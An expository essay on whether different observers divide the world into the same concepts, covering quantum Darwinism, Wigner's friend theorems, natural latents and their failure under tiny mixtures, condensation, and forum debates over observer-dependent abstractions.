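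Zurek (2015), in *Classical selection and quantum Darwinism*, replied that a universe without parts has no measurement problem, because it contains no apparatus to record a result. He argued that if the problem can't be stated without assuming systems, its solution may assume them too. This is a fair defence of quantum Darwinism as a theory of measurement, but it is less help to natural abstraction, which is supposed to explain why different minds divide the world into the same things.

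Brandão and colleagues weaken the assumption by letting any of the subsystems serve as the system, but they still take the list of subsystems as given. Riedel (2016), in *Classical Branch Structure from Spatial Redundancy in a Many-Body Wavefunction*, assumes only that the world consists of small sites in space. He looks for quantities recorded in several separate regions and asks when all such quantities can be combined into one description.

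Having two records of each quantity does not guarantee that the quantities are compatible. A pair of entangled qubits can match perfectly when observers measure both in one way, and also when they measure both in another, incompatible way, so each of two incompatible quantities has two records. Some states used to correct errors in quantum computers can have any number of records of two incompatible quantities, but those records must stretch across one another in space. Riedel proved that, for a fixed distance ℓ, all quantities with at least three records are compatible if each record fits in a sphere of radius ℓ and is separated from the others by at least ℓ. Together, these quantities determine a single way of splitting the quantum state into branches, each with definite values for all of them.

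Riedel admits that the choice of ℓ is unexplained and that he hasn't shown the result to be stable when records are imperfect. Still, space is a much more modest assumption than trees and cats. Embedded observers plausibly share a space, since each occupies a different region of it. The theory of natural latents needs a similar starting point, because it gives no method for dividing the world into X1 and X2.

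### Wigner's friend

The results on quantum Darwinism concern information that has spread too far for anyone to collect. The physicist Eugene Wigner imagined a friend in a sealed laboratory who measures a qubit and sees 0 or 1. Wigner, who is outside, describes the whole laboratory as a superposition of "the friend saw 0" and "the friend saw 1". With enough control over the laboratory, he could confirm this description by measuring everything in it, including the friend.

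Brukner (2018), in *A no-go theorem for observer-independent facts*, used two such laboratories. Charlie and Debbie, inside, each measure one of two entangled particles. Alice, outside Charlie's laboratory, can either ask for his result, A1, or make a measurement on the entire laboratory, with result A2. Bob has the same choice with Debbie's, giving B1 or B2. Suppose all four results have definite values whatever Alice and Bob choose to do, and consider four statements:

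A1 = B1, A1 = B2, A2 = B1, A2 ≠ B2.

If the first three are true, A2 and B2 must be equal, so the fourth is false. At most three of the statements can therefore be true at once, and under any joint distribution their probabilities sum to at most 3. With suitable labels for the results, quantum mechanics gives each statement a probability of about 85%, for a total of 3.41, so no joint distribution exists, as with the three coins under cups.

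Brukner concludes that at least one of four assumptions is false: quantum mechanics applies even to observers, a choice made in one place doesn't influence distant results, the choices are free, and the results are facts for everyone. One response is to deny that A1 and A2 both have values when Alice makes only one of the measurements. Bong, Utreras-Alarcón and colleagues thought Brukner's last assumption was open to this response (*Testing the reality of Wigner's friend's observations*, 2019), but *Reassessing the strength of a class of Wigner's friend no-go theorems* (2022) disputes their reading of the assumption.

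Bong and colleagues proved a stronger theorem that gives values only to results somebody actually observes. Let c and d be the results that Charlie and Debbie see, let x and y be Alice's and Bob's choices, and let a and b be what they find. The first assumption is that there is a joint distribution P(a, b, c, d | x, y), in which a = c whenever Alice simply asks Charlie, and b = d whenever Bob asks Debbie. The others are that the friends' results don't depend on later choices, and that distant choices have no influence:

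P(c, d | x, y) = P(c, d),

P(a | c, d, x, y) = P(a | c, d, x), and similarly for b.

With two options each for Alice and Bob, these assumptions restrict the results exactly as much as Bell's 1964 theorem does. With three options they are less restrictive, but quantum mechanics still violates them. Bong and colleagues observed the violation in an experiment where a photon's path took the place of each friend. Few people would call a photon's path an observer, so the experiment confirms the quantum predictions but doesn't settle whether they hold for people. *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* (2026) describes a version in which the friend is a human-level AI running on a quantum computer, whose operations could be reversed.

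*A possibilistic no-go theorem on the Wigner's friend paradox* (Haddara and Cavalcanti, 2022) gives a version of the theorem that uses only which events are possible, not their probabilities. A subjectivist therefore can't avoid the theorem by denying that the results have objective probabilities.

The theorems don't contradict quantum Darwinism. When Alice asks Charlie for his result, they agree. The contradiction in the theorems comes from experiments in which she erases every record of his result, which she can do only if no record has escaped. Zurek notes that a single photon carrying information about Schrödinger's cat is enough to decohere it, and that no observer can catch up with the photon. Erasing every record is therefore hopeless in practice for trees and thermometers. Anyone who keeps quantum mechanics universal and gives up absolute results can still explain why people agree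 about trees. In Zurek's *Quantum Theory of the Classical* (2022), other branches may exist, but observers perceive only data consistent with their own branch. Still, the claim that everything any observer sees fits into one joint distribution is a physical hypothesis that could be false.

### What a change of prior leaves intact

Redundancy also helps in ordinary probability, where the quantum problems don't arise. Suppose a dealer draws a silver or copper coin and prepares two envelopes. He puts a note naming the metal and a red or black playing card in each. Alice and Bob both know about the notes, but Alice thinks the dealer picks the cards independently, while Bob thinks he tends to pick two of the same colour. Their probabilities for the cards, given the metal, are as follows.

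| | Second card red | Second card black |
|---|---|---|
| First card red | Alice 0.25, Bob 0.40 | Alice 0.25, Bob 0.10 |
| First card black | Alice 0.25, Bob 0.10 | Alice 0.25, Bob 0.40 |

They may also disagree about the metal. Suppose Alice gives silver a probability of 50% and Bob gives it 90%. If Alice opens the first envelope and Bob the second, they will immediately agree about the metal.

Exact redundancy survives any change of prior that preserves the support, which is the set of outcomes with positive probability. If f₁(X1) = f₂(X2) with certainty under a distribution P over X1 and X2, then P gives probability zero to every outcome in which the two functions differ. Any distribution Q with the same support also gives those outcomes probability zero, so the functions are equal with certainty under Q too. When there are infinitely many outcomes, it is enough for Q to be absolutely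 continuous with respect to P. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem uses the same condition to show that predictions converge with unlimited shared evidence, whereas the redundancy carries over before any evidence is observed.

For Alice, the metal makes the two envelopes independent, so it is an exact natural latent. For Bob, mediation fails because the cards still match 80% of the time once he knows the metal, which leaves 0.278 bits of dependence. Their distributions have the same support and differ only in the probabilities.

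Alice's concept still translates into Bob's, because the metal is a redund for Bob and any mediator he uses must determine it. But his latent must also contain information about how the dealer picks the cards, and nothing in hers corresponds to that. If Bob's model also had an exact natural latent, each latent would determine the other, even though Alice and Bob violate Agreement on Observables. For exact natural latents, a common support is enough, without a common distribution.

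### When the records are imperfect

Exact redundancy is rare, since a little noise usually destroys it, as it destroys Gács–Körner common information. Suppose instead that Alice can recover a latent from one observable with a failure rate of d, by her own probabilities P. Suppose also that Bob's probability Q for any outcome is never more than c times hers. (If the latent isn't a function of the observables, this must hold for the latent and the observables together.) Let F be the set of outcomes in which the recovery fails. Then

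Q(F) = Σ_F Q(x) ≤ Σ_F c·P(x) = c·P(F) = cd.

Bob's failure rate is at most c times Alice's. If two observers read different records and each has this guarantee, they disagree at most 2cd of the time.

Carol's coin illustrates the bound. If she guesses the median of one batch of 1,000 flips from the median of another, then by her probabilities she is wrong about 1.8% of the time. For someone with the prior Beta(10, 2), which favours heads, c is about 4.3, so his failure rate is at most 7.6%. His actual rate is about 0.2%, because the medians rarely differ unless the coin is nearly fair, which he thinks is unlikely. For the spectator who is certain that the coin is fair, c is about 36 and the bound is 64%. His actual failure rate is 50%, so Carol's concept is no use to him, as the high bound suggested.

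The bound is most useful when people disagree about the latent but agree about how the records depend on it, because c then depends only on their priors for the latent. With Alice's original bag of 90% and 10% coins, the majority face in five flips fails to identify the coin 0.9% of the time. If Alice's prior for the heads-heavy coin is 50% and Bob's is 80%, c is 1.6, so Bob's failure rate is at most 1.4%. More flips reduce d towards zero while c stays at 1.6.

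If people disagree about how reliable the records are, c can grow faster than d shrinks. Suppose 100 witnesses independently report whether a light was on, and Alice thinks each is wrong 10% of the time while Bob thinks 20%. Bob's probability that all 100 are wrong is 2¹⁰⁰ times hers, so the bound becomes useless. Yet even by Bob's figures, the majority would fail only about twice in 100 billion cases. Both can therefore rely on the majority, but showing this requires looking at which failures are likely instead of at the worst ratio.

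The bound also doesn't cover mediation, which can fail when even a little of another distribution is mixed in. It doesn't apply either if Bob thinks something is possible that Alice has ruled out, because then no finite c exists. An observer who suspects the dealer of putting different notes in the two envelopes can't infer one note from the other with certainty.

Many records can also share one mistake. *Quantum Darwinism through apparatus-mediated environmental recording* (2026) studies systems whose information reaches the environment through a measuring apparatus. If the apparatus sometimes flips the result before the environment copies it, collecting more copies doesn't remove the error. Similarly, if a newspaper misprints a football score, thousands of readers will agree about the printed score whatever their priors, but someone who was at the match will disagree with them.

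## Observers who almost agree, 2024 to 2026

Two observers who learn from experience will rarely give exactly the same probability to anything, so the natural latents theorem is of little practical use unless it also holds when their probabilities are nearly equal. In 2025 a reader of the theorem described what such a version would offer. An AI with far more computing power than a person will get a little more information out of the same data, so their probabilities won't match exactly. But under this version, wherever the person's predictions were only slightly worse, a mapping between the AI's latents and the person's would still have to exist.

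Wentworth and Lorell had looked for such a version in June 2024. They hoped to show that if two agents' distributions are close in KL divergence, their natural latents contain nearly the same information. Instead they found a counterexample, which they published as *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*.

### A channel that copies or scrambles

A channel takes in a string X1 of a million random bits and puts out another million-bit string, X2. Either it copies its input perfectly, or its output is pure noise. Call the distribution for a copying channel P₀ and the one for a noisy channel Q₀. Alice is nearly sure that the channel copies, and Bob is nearly sure that it is noisy, but each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in a quadrillion:

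P = (1 − 2⁻⁵⁰)P₀ + 2⁻⁵⁰Q₀ for Alice,

Q = 2⁻⁵⁰P₀ + (1 − 2⁻⁵⁰)Q₀ for Bob.

The KL divergence between Alice's and Bob's distributions is about 50 bits in each direction, so one transmission supplies about 50 bits of evidence whichever of them is right. Alice expects the two strings to match nearly always and gives any matching pair about 2⁵⁰ times the probability that Bob does. Bob expects them to differ nearly always and gives any differing pair about 2⁵⁰ times the probability that Alice does.

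Alice uses the input string as her latent. Bob, who sees nothing to explain, uses a constant.

| | Alice's latent | Bob's latent |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation error, in bits | 0 | 0.0000000009 |
| Largest redundancy error, in bits | 0.0000000009 | 0 |
| Information about the strings, in bits | 1,000,000 | 0 |

Each observer's latent is natural to within a billionth of a bit under that observer's own probabilities, yet the two latents differ by a million bits. In general, if the strings have N bits and each observer gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻ᴹ, the errors are about N/2ᴹ bits, the KL divergence is about M bits, and the latents differ by N bits. When M is large, N can be far larger than M while the errors stay tiny, so the difference between the latents has no bound proportional to the KL divergence.

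The c·d bound explains what went wrong. It limits how far a record's failure rate can rise under someone else's probabilities. Alice's latent can't be read from the output if the strings differ, and she gives that a probability of d = 2⁻⁵⁰. But Bob gives those outcomes up to c = 2⁵⁰ times her probability, so cd is 1 and the bound doesn't rule out any failure rate. The same factor raises the mediation error of Bob's latent from a billionth of a bit by his probabilities to a million bits by Alice's.

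Alice and Bob agree about what is possible, since both give every pair of strings a nonzero probability. When two distributions have the same support, any exact natural latents over them must match, but that result is vacuous here because neither distribution has one. Wentworth and Lorell had described probabilities of zero as "extremely load-bearing" for exact natural latents, and a tiny mixture removes all the zeros. *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share*, posted in June 2026, calls the collapse of Gács–Körner common information under one per cent of noise "essentially the tiny-mixtures problem". The two are related, but the channel is the more serious problem because it shows that approximate latents, which were allowed because of noise, can fail too.

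### Would merged opinions be close enough?

If the same channel carries every message, one transmission will settle Alice and Bob's disagreement. Two random million-bit strings practically never match by chance, so a match would convince Bob that the channel copies, and a mismatch would convince Alice that it doesn't. The counterexample therefore concerns two people who have not yet seen a transmission, and one might hope that it disappears once shared evidence brings their opinions together.

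It doesn't disappear completely. Suppose Carol is now certain that the next output will be noise, while Dan gives a probability of 0.001 that it will be a copy. Their probabilities for any event differ by at most 0.001, so they almost agree by the measure used in the Blackwell–Dubins theorem. But the mutual information between the strings is zero under Carol's distribution and about 0.001 × 1,000,000, or 1,000 bits, under Dan's.

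Dan also has an excellent natural latent for those 1,000 bits, a variable that equals the common string if the two strings match and is blank if they don't. Once he knows this latent, the strings are practically independent. Someone who sees only one string is unsure only whether the other matches it, which leaves 0.011 bits of uncertainty about the latent. For Carol the same variable is practically always blank and carries no information, so she doesn't need it.

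The KL divergence between Carol and Dan depends heavily on which of them is right. If Carol is right, each transmission gives only 0.0014 bits of evidence against Dan. If Dan is right, each transmission gives an average of about 1,000 bits against Carol, nearly all of it from the one transmission in a thousand that gets through.

The size of the problem depends on how much there is to observe. A probability of ε for copying adds about εN bits for strings of N bits, so with 1,000-bit strings Dan's extra information would be only about one bit. For any fixed finite set of observables, opinions that keep getting closer will eventually be close enough, but this can take a very long time. Reducing Dan's 1,000 bits to one would require ε to be a thousand times smaller. If the distance between two people's opinions falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of observations, as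 it did for people with different Beta priors over a coin's bias, they would need a million times as much evidence. Ordinary observers can face this problem, since a single photograph can contain millions of bits.

### Other measures of closeness

One repair is to measure closeness differently. Wentworth and Lorell thought Alice's and Bob's distributions were intuitively far apart, and that a small KL divergence perhaps shouldn't count as closeness. But they were reluctant to give up KL divergence, because they wanted to connect their theory to thermodynamics and needed error bounds in terms of information. Total variation distance would exclude their counterexample, since by that measure Alice's and Bob's distributions are almost as far apart as two distributions can be, but it would not exclude the case of Carol and Dan.

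A stricter measure is the factor c from the c·d bound. If Alice has an exact mediator and Bob's joint probabilities for the latent and observables are never more than c times hers, then his mediation error is at most log₂ c bits. The bound holds because his mediation error is the KL divergence from his distribution to the nearest one with the required independence, and Alice's distribution has that independence. For the playing cards in the two envelopes, c is 1.6 given the metal of the coin, so the bound is 0.68 bits, while Bob's actual error is 0.278 bits.

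Such a measure would make the theorem safe for both channels, but it requires a kind of agreement that evidence may not produce. Carol's and Dan's probabilities differ by less than 0.001 for every event, yet Dan's probability for any particular matching pair is more than 2⁹⁹⁹⁹⁰⁰ times Carol's. The merging theorems guarantee small differences between probabilities, but they don't guarantee ratios close to 1.

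A commenter on *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* suggested counting two distributions as close if similar policies work well in both, because people want abstractions in order to control the world. That would require a measure that accounts for interventions, and nobody in the discussion supplied one that worked.

### The resampled latent

Wentworth and Lorell also considered restricting which natural latents the agents may use. Any distribution has a latent that is natural with an error close to the smallest possible. For the channel, this latent is a pair of fresh strings, one drawn from the agent's probabilities for X1 given the actual X2 and the other from its probabilities for X2 given the actual X1. With more variables, the latent contains a fresh draw of each variable given the actual values of all the others.

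For Bob, each fresh string is nearly always noise, with a 2⁻⁵⁰ chance of being a copy of an actual string, while for Alice, each is nearly always a copy, with a 2⁻⁵⁰ chance of being noise. These latents still differ by about a million bits in how much they reveal about X. But if both observers suppose the latent has a particular value, their resulting distributions for X differ by only about 100 bits on average. They therefore disagree strongly about which values to expect, but much less about what each value implies about X.

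In July 2024 Wentworth and Lorell added a proof that this works in general, though with a bound they called mediocre. If there are n variables and the KL divergence between the agents' distributions is D, adding the fresh draws to the comparison increases the divergence by at most D per variable, so the total is at most (n + 1)D. For the channel, this bound is 150 bits. If two people's distributions over pictures of a million pixels differ by 0.01 bits, it is about 10,000 bits. Wentworth and Lorell suggested applying latents to a few variables at a time, and expected that someone could improve the factor of n.

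### Assuming a true distribution

Their third proposal was to assume that the environment follows some "true distribution" and that both agents look for latents that are approximately natural over it, as far as the agents can tell. They expected the resulting theory to have a "Fristonian flavor", after the neuroscientist Karl Friston, who describes organisms as minimising the surprise in what they sense.

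Wentworth and Lorell explicitly proposed the assumption that the objection attacks, that observers share one true distribution. They offered it as a way to repair a theorem and gave no argument that such a distribution exists. It would simplify the mathematics, because if Alice's and Bob's latents are both natural over one distribution, the original theorem applies to that distribution regardless of what either person believes.

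The proposal needs the words "as far as they can tell" because agents can't observe the whole distribution directly, but those words bring back the difficulty. Suppose the channel really copies. Bob checks his constant against his own probabilities and finds an error of a billionth of a bit, but over the true distribution the error is a million bits. He could discover this from a single transmission. For Dan's rarer copies, he would need to watch about a thousand transmissions, and for copies that happen once in a quadrillion, he would never discover it in practice. A true distribution gives the agents the same thing to approximate, as Lewis's objective chances do, but each agent still has to approximate it well enough to test a latent against it.

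### Latents that survive a change of weights

Alice and Bob consider the same two accounts of the channel and differ only in the weights they give them. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution*, posted in August 2024, contains a theorem about this kind of difference. The question behind it was what makes a marker's redness the same thing as a car's redness.

Start with several distributions P₁, …, P_k over the same variables, and mix them with weights α₁, …, α_k that add up to 1. Suppose a latent is approximately natural over the mixture and stays so when the weights change. Then it is approximately natural over each P_j. This is obvious if the latent's error stays within ε for all weights, because the weights can put everything on P_j. The more interesting version assumes only that the error is ε at the present weights and that its rate of change there is zero. The error over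 P_j is then at most

ε / α_j.

For redundancy, this holds even without the condition about the rate of change, because the error over the mixture is at least the weighted average of the separate errors. An error of 0.01 bits over the mixture becomes at most 0.02 bits over a distribution with half the weight, but a weight of 2⁻⁵⁰ makes the bound useless. The factor 1/α_j plays the same role as c, since P_j gives no outcome more than 1/α_j times the probability that the mixture gives it.

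A commenter illustrated the theorem with a trading firm that averages several models of the stock market. Suppose market factors explain the connections between share prices, and analysts can estimate them equally well from either half of an alphabetical list of stocks. If this remains true however the firm weights its models, then every model must take market factors into account. If one model produces random prices, market factors will stop working as a latent as the firm gives that model more weight.

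In the channel, the message that got through is a latent of this robust kind. The table gives each latent's largest error, in bits.

| Probability of copying | Constant | Input string | Message that got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2⁻⁵⁰ | 0.0000000009 | 1,000,000 | almost 0 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.011 |
| 0.5 | 500,000 | 500,000 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 999,000 | 1,000 | 0.011 |
| 1 − 2⁻⁵⁰ | 1,000,000 | 0.0000000009 | almost 0 |

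The constant and the input string each work at one end of the table but fail badly at the other. The message that got through is never wrong by more than one bit, so Alice, Bob, Carol and Dan could all use it and would disagree only about how often it is blank.

This seems to me the wrong place to look for a guarantee but the right place to look for a shared concept.

Bob doesn't have to adopt the message that got through as a latent, because he loses only a billionth of a bit by leaving it out. But if observers prefer latents that would still work if they changed their minds, they can share a latent without sharing a distribution. De Finetti's multisubjective results have the same form. The observers do need to share the list of accounts. If Frank suspects that the channel sometimes outputs the string backwards, he can no longer infer from a mismatch that nothing got through, so he needs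 a different latent.

### The same data instead of the same probabilities

*A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* does without probability distributions. A customer in a foreign bar points at an unfamiliar drink and orders "one of those". The customer and the bartender are both Solomonoff inductors, idealised reasoners that consider every program that could have produced their data and favour the short ones. The bartender might have sorted drinks by alcohol content and the customer by colour, so why does the customer get the expected drink after pointing at just one example?

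The post encodes the drinks in the bar as strings of bits, x1, …, xn. In place of entropy it uses Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), the length of the shortest program that outputs x. A string Λ mediates if Λ, plus a separate remainder for each drink, describes all the drinks in at most ε bits more than the shortest possible description of this form. A string Λ′ is redundant if, for each drink on its own, Λ′ plus a remainder comes within ε′ bits of the shortest description of that drink. It follows that

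K(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ O(ε + ε′ + log K(x)),

where O allows for a constant factor. A short program can therefore compute Λ′ from Λ. If the customer and the bartender each find a string that meets both conditions, each string is easy to compute from the other.

This deals with the original counterexample, because Alice and Bob find the same natural latent whatever they believed beforehand. Once a message has gone through the channel, they have two actual strings to describe. If the strings match, the shortest description states the string once, and that string is the natural latent. If the strings are unrelated, they have nothing in common and the latent is empty.

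In 2025 Wentworth cited this version as robust where the probabilistic theorem isn't. A reader objected that it still assumes both agents observe the same data points. *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* acknowledges this, calling the assumption that both inductors see all the same drinks its "most egregious simplification". It also assumes that they use the same Turing machine, the idealised computer that runs the programs.

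The shared machine is a smaller problem than the shared data. Switching machines changes any complexity by at most about the length of a program that translates between them, however much data there is. If that program takes 1,000 bits, the change is trivial for a latent of a million bits, though not for a simple one. The need for shared data is harder to remove. If the customer sees the drinks from the front and the bartender sees them from behind, they have different strings, and the theorem doesn't compare latents over different strings. So although the algorithmic version helps observers who start from different priors, it doesn't help those who see different parts of the world.

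### Should Alice and Bob share concepts at all?

Several commenters on *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* doubted that the counterexample was a problem. One imagined a new paper with a clever experiment that decides between two competing theories of the brain's activity. The result might take very few bits to state, yet researchers would start dividing the brain into different parts, perhaps after reading only the abstract and the authors' names. The number of bits needed to change someone's view of a system therefore has little to do with the system's size, and there is no reason to expect a 50-bit difference to be harmless. Another commenter expected concepts to change abruptly at certain points, as matter does when it freezes, but hoped that such points would be rare.

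Others asked whether realistic agents differ in the way Alice and Bob do. Two AI systems with slightly different training data, or an AI and a person, may be close in some sense that KL divergence doesn't measure. One commenter doubted that a sensible agent would look for a single latent over a mixture. People with two incompatible hypotheses usually keep a separate set of concepts for each and try to find out which is right.

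These replies are convincing about Alice and Bob, who disagree about nearly everything the channel will do, so it would be strange if they had the same concepts. The replies are less convincing about Carol and Dan, who almost agree about every event. But keeping separate concepts for separate hypotheses would help there. Dan would have one set of concepts for a copy and another for noise, and Carol could understand both even though she never expects to use the first.

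### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, allows for many latents at different levels instead of one. *Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains it with an information desk where clerks answer visitors' questions from notebooks. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks several questions at once, the clerk must fetch every notebook with a matching tag, and the aim is to minimize the total text fetched. If questions about fluid mechanics and population dynamics both require differential equations, the equations should go in their own notebook with both tags, so that the clerk doesn't fetch the same material twice when a visitor asks about both.

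In the probabilistic version, given variables replace the questions and latents replace the notebooks. Suppose a dealer draws a silver or copper coin with equal probability. In each of three envelopes, he puts a note naming the metal and a randomly chosen red or black card. Each envelope then holds 2 bits. With one latent per envelope, answering a question about the first two envelopes requires 4 bits, although their joint entropy is only 3, because the metal is recorded twice. With one latent for the metal and one for each card, the same question requires 3 bits.

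A condensation is perfect if answering any set of questions takes no more information than the joint entropy of the answers. A concept here is a latent together with every latent that contributes to at least the same variables. Eisenstat proved that two perfect condensations of the same given variables contain the same concepts, in the sense that each concept in one is a function of the corresponding concept in the other. The concepts in nearly perfect condensations correspond approximately, though some information may end up in neighbouring concepts.

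Perfect condensation is as strict a condition as exact naturality. Anyone who sees a single given variable must be able to work out every latent that contributes to it. Some distributions have no perfect condensation, even approximately. For example, suppose three coins always show an even number of heads and are otherwise random. Any two of them are independent, so a perfect condensation can't have any latent that contributes to more than one coin. Answering a question about all three coins would then take 3 bits, but their joint entropy is only 2 bits.

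A comparison in March 2026 showed that the mathematics of the two theories is closely connected. You can build a condensation from a natural latent by using it as the latent that contributes to every variable and storing each variable separately below it. This at most doubles the error. Conversely, all the latents in a condensation that contribute to more than one variable together form a natural latent in a weaker sense, because recovering it may take all the variables but one. It is natural in the usual sense if there is no further structure among smaller groups of variables. The agreement theorem for natural latents is a special case of the one for condensation.

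This connection also means that tiny mixtures affect condensation. Alice's input string and Bob's constant each give a condensation that is within a few billionths of a bit of perfect under its owner's probabilities, yet the two differ by a million bits. Eisenstat's theorem doesn't apply to them because it compares two sets of latents for one joint distribution, which amounts to assuming Agreement on Observables.

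Eisenstat (2026), in *Research Directions in Condensation*, relaxes a different requirement. In an almost perfect condensation, a latent need not be recoverable from every variable it contributes to, only from any large enough group of them. This allows latents such as the bias of a die, which no single roll reveals. His example uses many dice with unknown biases, and each observation is the sum of two rolls from different dice. If each die contributes to enough observations and no two dice contribute to nearly the same ones, any two almost perfect condensations should match latent for latent.

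Without such a separation the match is looser, which Eisenstat illustrates with a random walk, in which someone repeatedly steps left or right at random. Alice summarises the walk by noting the position at certain times, including step 500. Bob chooses other times, including steps 480 and 520. None of his latents is the same as hers, but those two positions determine the position at step 500 to within about 3 steps, compared with 22 for someone who knows only the starting point. So each of Alice's latents corresponds to a few of Bob's. This seems more realistic than an exact match as a picture of how two observers' concepts might be related, although Alice and Bob must still agree about how the walk behaves.

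The observers must also agree on the given variables. Demski notes that dividing observations into variables already imposes a conceptual frame, and he prefers to treat the given variables as questions that interest someone. In the best case, how often people ask each question doesn't matter. But observers with different lists of questions may need different summaries, and the theorem does not compare them.

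In *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting*, Gillen describes an algorithmic version of condensation, in which a main program and a list of strings must reproduce a fixed set of observations. For a picture of two red squares on black, there would ideally be one string for the idea of a red square, one for each particular square and one for the background. This version needs no probability distribution over the data, but everyone has to start from the same picture. It also fails for a random string in which 70% of the bits are ones, because each bit needs its own string at least one bit long, so the information about the 70% goes unused. A more general approach, which Gillen attributes to Eisenstat, has the main program assign probabilities to the other strings.

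According to Demski, Eisenstat considers Wentworth's theory too objective because it suggests that there is one correct way to represent the world. Eisenstat prefers to speak of what different agents have in common. Demski points out that Eisenstat's mathematics doesn't reflect this preference, since it also gives conditions under which there is a single correct set of latents, up to relabelling. But that set is correct only for a particular list of questions and distribution over the answers, and condensation doesn't explain how two embedded observers would come to have the same list and distribution.

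## The dispute over observer-dependent abstractions, from 2024

If two observers ask the same questions and assign nearly the same probabilities to the answers, their agreement could come from the world or from similarities between the observers. Wentworth and his critics argued about this in 2024, and one of their main examples was gas pressure.

### Does pressure depend on who is looking?

One critic asked Wentworth to consider someone who cares only about the position of a single molecule in a box of gas. Pressure gives no information about where that molecule is, so it seems useful only to people who care about large-scale patterns.

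Wentworth answered that observers can't freely choose which features of the gas to track, because chaos quickly amplifies small measurement errors, as it does on the billiard table. In air at room temperature, even someone who knew every molecule's position to a trillionth of a nanometre would lose track of them within about a nanosecond. Pressure, volume and temperature are therefore as useful as all the observer's measurements for predicting where a molecule will be much later.

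This is right. The three numbers are enough for this observer, but volume alone would be too, since all anyone can predict is that the molecule will be somewhere in the box. Wentworth accepted a similar exception, that someone who cares only about something unpredictable has no use for any summary.

The critic then pointed out that limited precision is a fact about the observer. An observer with different senses can distinguish different states of the gas, and may need a different summary. Wentworth agreed, but argued that capable observers who keep extending their senses should eventually be able to distinguish much the same things. If a player learns how to win a game only near the end, they should first gather resources, tools and information, which are useful for almost any goal. Similarly, people can't see infrared light, but they built thermal cameras. The critic found this reasonable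 but wanted a quantitative argument, which neither of them had.

### Four ways to lose a concept

*Abstractions are not Natural*, a forum post from later in 2024, attributes shared concepts almost entirely to similarities between observers. Its author offers to take any concept and describe an observer who lacks it, by changing one of four things. The same changes produce observers who lack the concept of pressure.

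| What changes | Example in the post | A similar change for pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Senses | Only the system with a colour camera learns "blue" | An observer has no way to sense force |
| Surroundings | An islander who has never met a laptop has no concept of one | An observer lives in a vacuum |
| Limits on memory | A program with a rule for every pixel doesn't need to group them | An observer can track every molecule |
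| Goals | Players with different scoring rules group pixels differently | An observer cares about one molecule |

The pixels belong to a game on a board six squares wide and six high. A player moves a cursor around the board and can switch squares between black and white. Suppose the first player scores for black squares in the top half and white squares in the bottom half. A program with a separate rule for each square and colour needs 72 rules, while one that groups the squares into two halves needs only four. A second player, with the same board, senses and memory, scores for white squares on the outer rim and black squares in the middle, and so groups the squares into rim and middle. Half of the rim and half of the middle lie in the top half of the board, so knowing which half a square is in gives no information about whether it is on the rim or in the middle.

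The post concludes that if natural abstraction applies only to observers alike in all four respects, it comes close to the trivial claim that identical observers have identical concepts.

The most detailed reply accepted only that observers need similar surroundings. It argued that different senses matter less as observers become more capable, as people showed when they learned to use radio and ultraviolet light. Different goals and constraints shouldn't matter much either, as long as they reward general-purpose abilities and the observers acquire those abilities. If such observers still failed to converge, that would be strong evidence against the hypothesis. The reply also held that each environment has its own countable set of natural abstractions, and that weaker observers use different parts of it. Observers have to use these abstractions to reason both correctly and efficiently. Simulating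 every molecule of a gas could give correct answers, but it would take an enormous amount of computation, while a badly chosen concept could take little computation but give wrong answers.

This is persuasive for pressure, because so many projects involve pumps, weather or breathing. It is less persuasive for the pixel game, where no amount of ability would make the two halves useful to the second player. Another commenter suggested putting both players on one board. Each would then have to predict the other's moves, and so would have a reason to learn the other's groups. This setup suits embedded observers, who are part of one another's surroundings, but it also means some concepts are useful only because somebody else already cares about them.

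### What agents with different goals would all keep

*Natural Abstraction*, another forum post, examines when agents with different goals would prefer to keep the same information. An agent sees the state of its environment but can remember only one of a limited number of messages about it. It then chooses an action using only that message.

A theorem of David Blackwell's, separate from his work on merging opinions, compares schemes for choosing messages. One scheme is at least as good as another for every possible goal if and only if the second can be produced from the first by discarding or scrambling information. An agent with the first scheme can do the scrambling itself, so it never does worse. If scrambling can't produce the second scheme, the second is better for some goal because it preserves a distinction that the first loses. So when two schemes sort the states into the same number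 of groups in different ways, neither is better for every goal. For example, dividing the board into halves is best for one player, while dividing it into rim and middle is best for the other.

Even a single agent may keep completely different information if its memory grows. Suppose a dealer hides a coin at random in one of 12 boxes, arranged in three rows of four. Alice sees where it goes but will remember only a brief note. Later she can win $10 by naming the correct row or $11 by naming the correct column, but she may try only one. If her note can store only one of three messages, she should record the row and always win $10, because recording the column would win her $11 only three quarters of the time. If it can store one of four messages, she should record the column and always win $11. The row and column are independent, so her new note tells her nothing about the row. A more capable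 observer's concepts therefore need not include those of a less capable one.

Agreement returns if every agent cares about the same part of the world and has enough memory. Let S be the part they care about and let x be an observation. *Natural Abstraction* builds on an earlier theorem of Wentworth's, which identifies the smallest summary that is best for every goal concerning S. Two observations x and x′ get the same message exactly when

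P(S | x) = P(S | x′).

Suppose S is everything anyone could measure about a gas an hour from now, and suppose pressure, volume and temperature contain all the information the instruments provide about S. An agent who cares about the force on a valve and one who cares about the gas's energy can both use the same three numbers. A smaller summary would not be enough for an agent who must be ready for any goal concerning S.

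This answers the critic better than Wentworth's original reply did, but the equation contains a probability distribution, and the objection is that observers may not share one. If Alice and Bob differ only in their priors for S, and neither rules out anything the other allows, they will still sort their observations into the same groups. They may sort them differently if they disagree about how the observations depend on S.

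### One reality, observed without loss

Researchers could test some of these claims on neural networks. A network represents a picture or a sentence as a list of numbers called an embedding, and usually gives similar things nearby embeddings. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), a few studies had found that more powerful networks represented things more similarly to one another, and a 2021 paper called this the "Anna Karenina scenario", after Tolstoy's line that all happy families are alike. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that networks converge because all their data come from the same reality.

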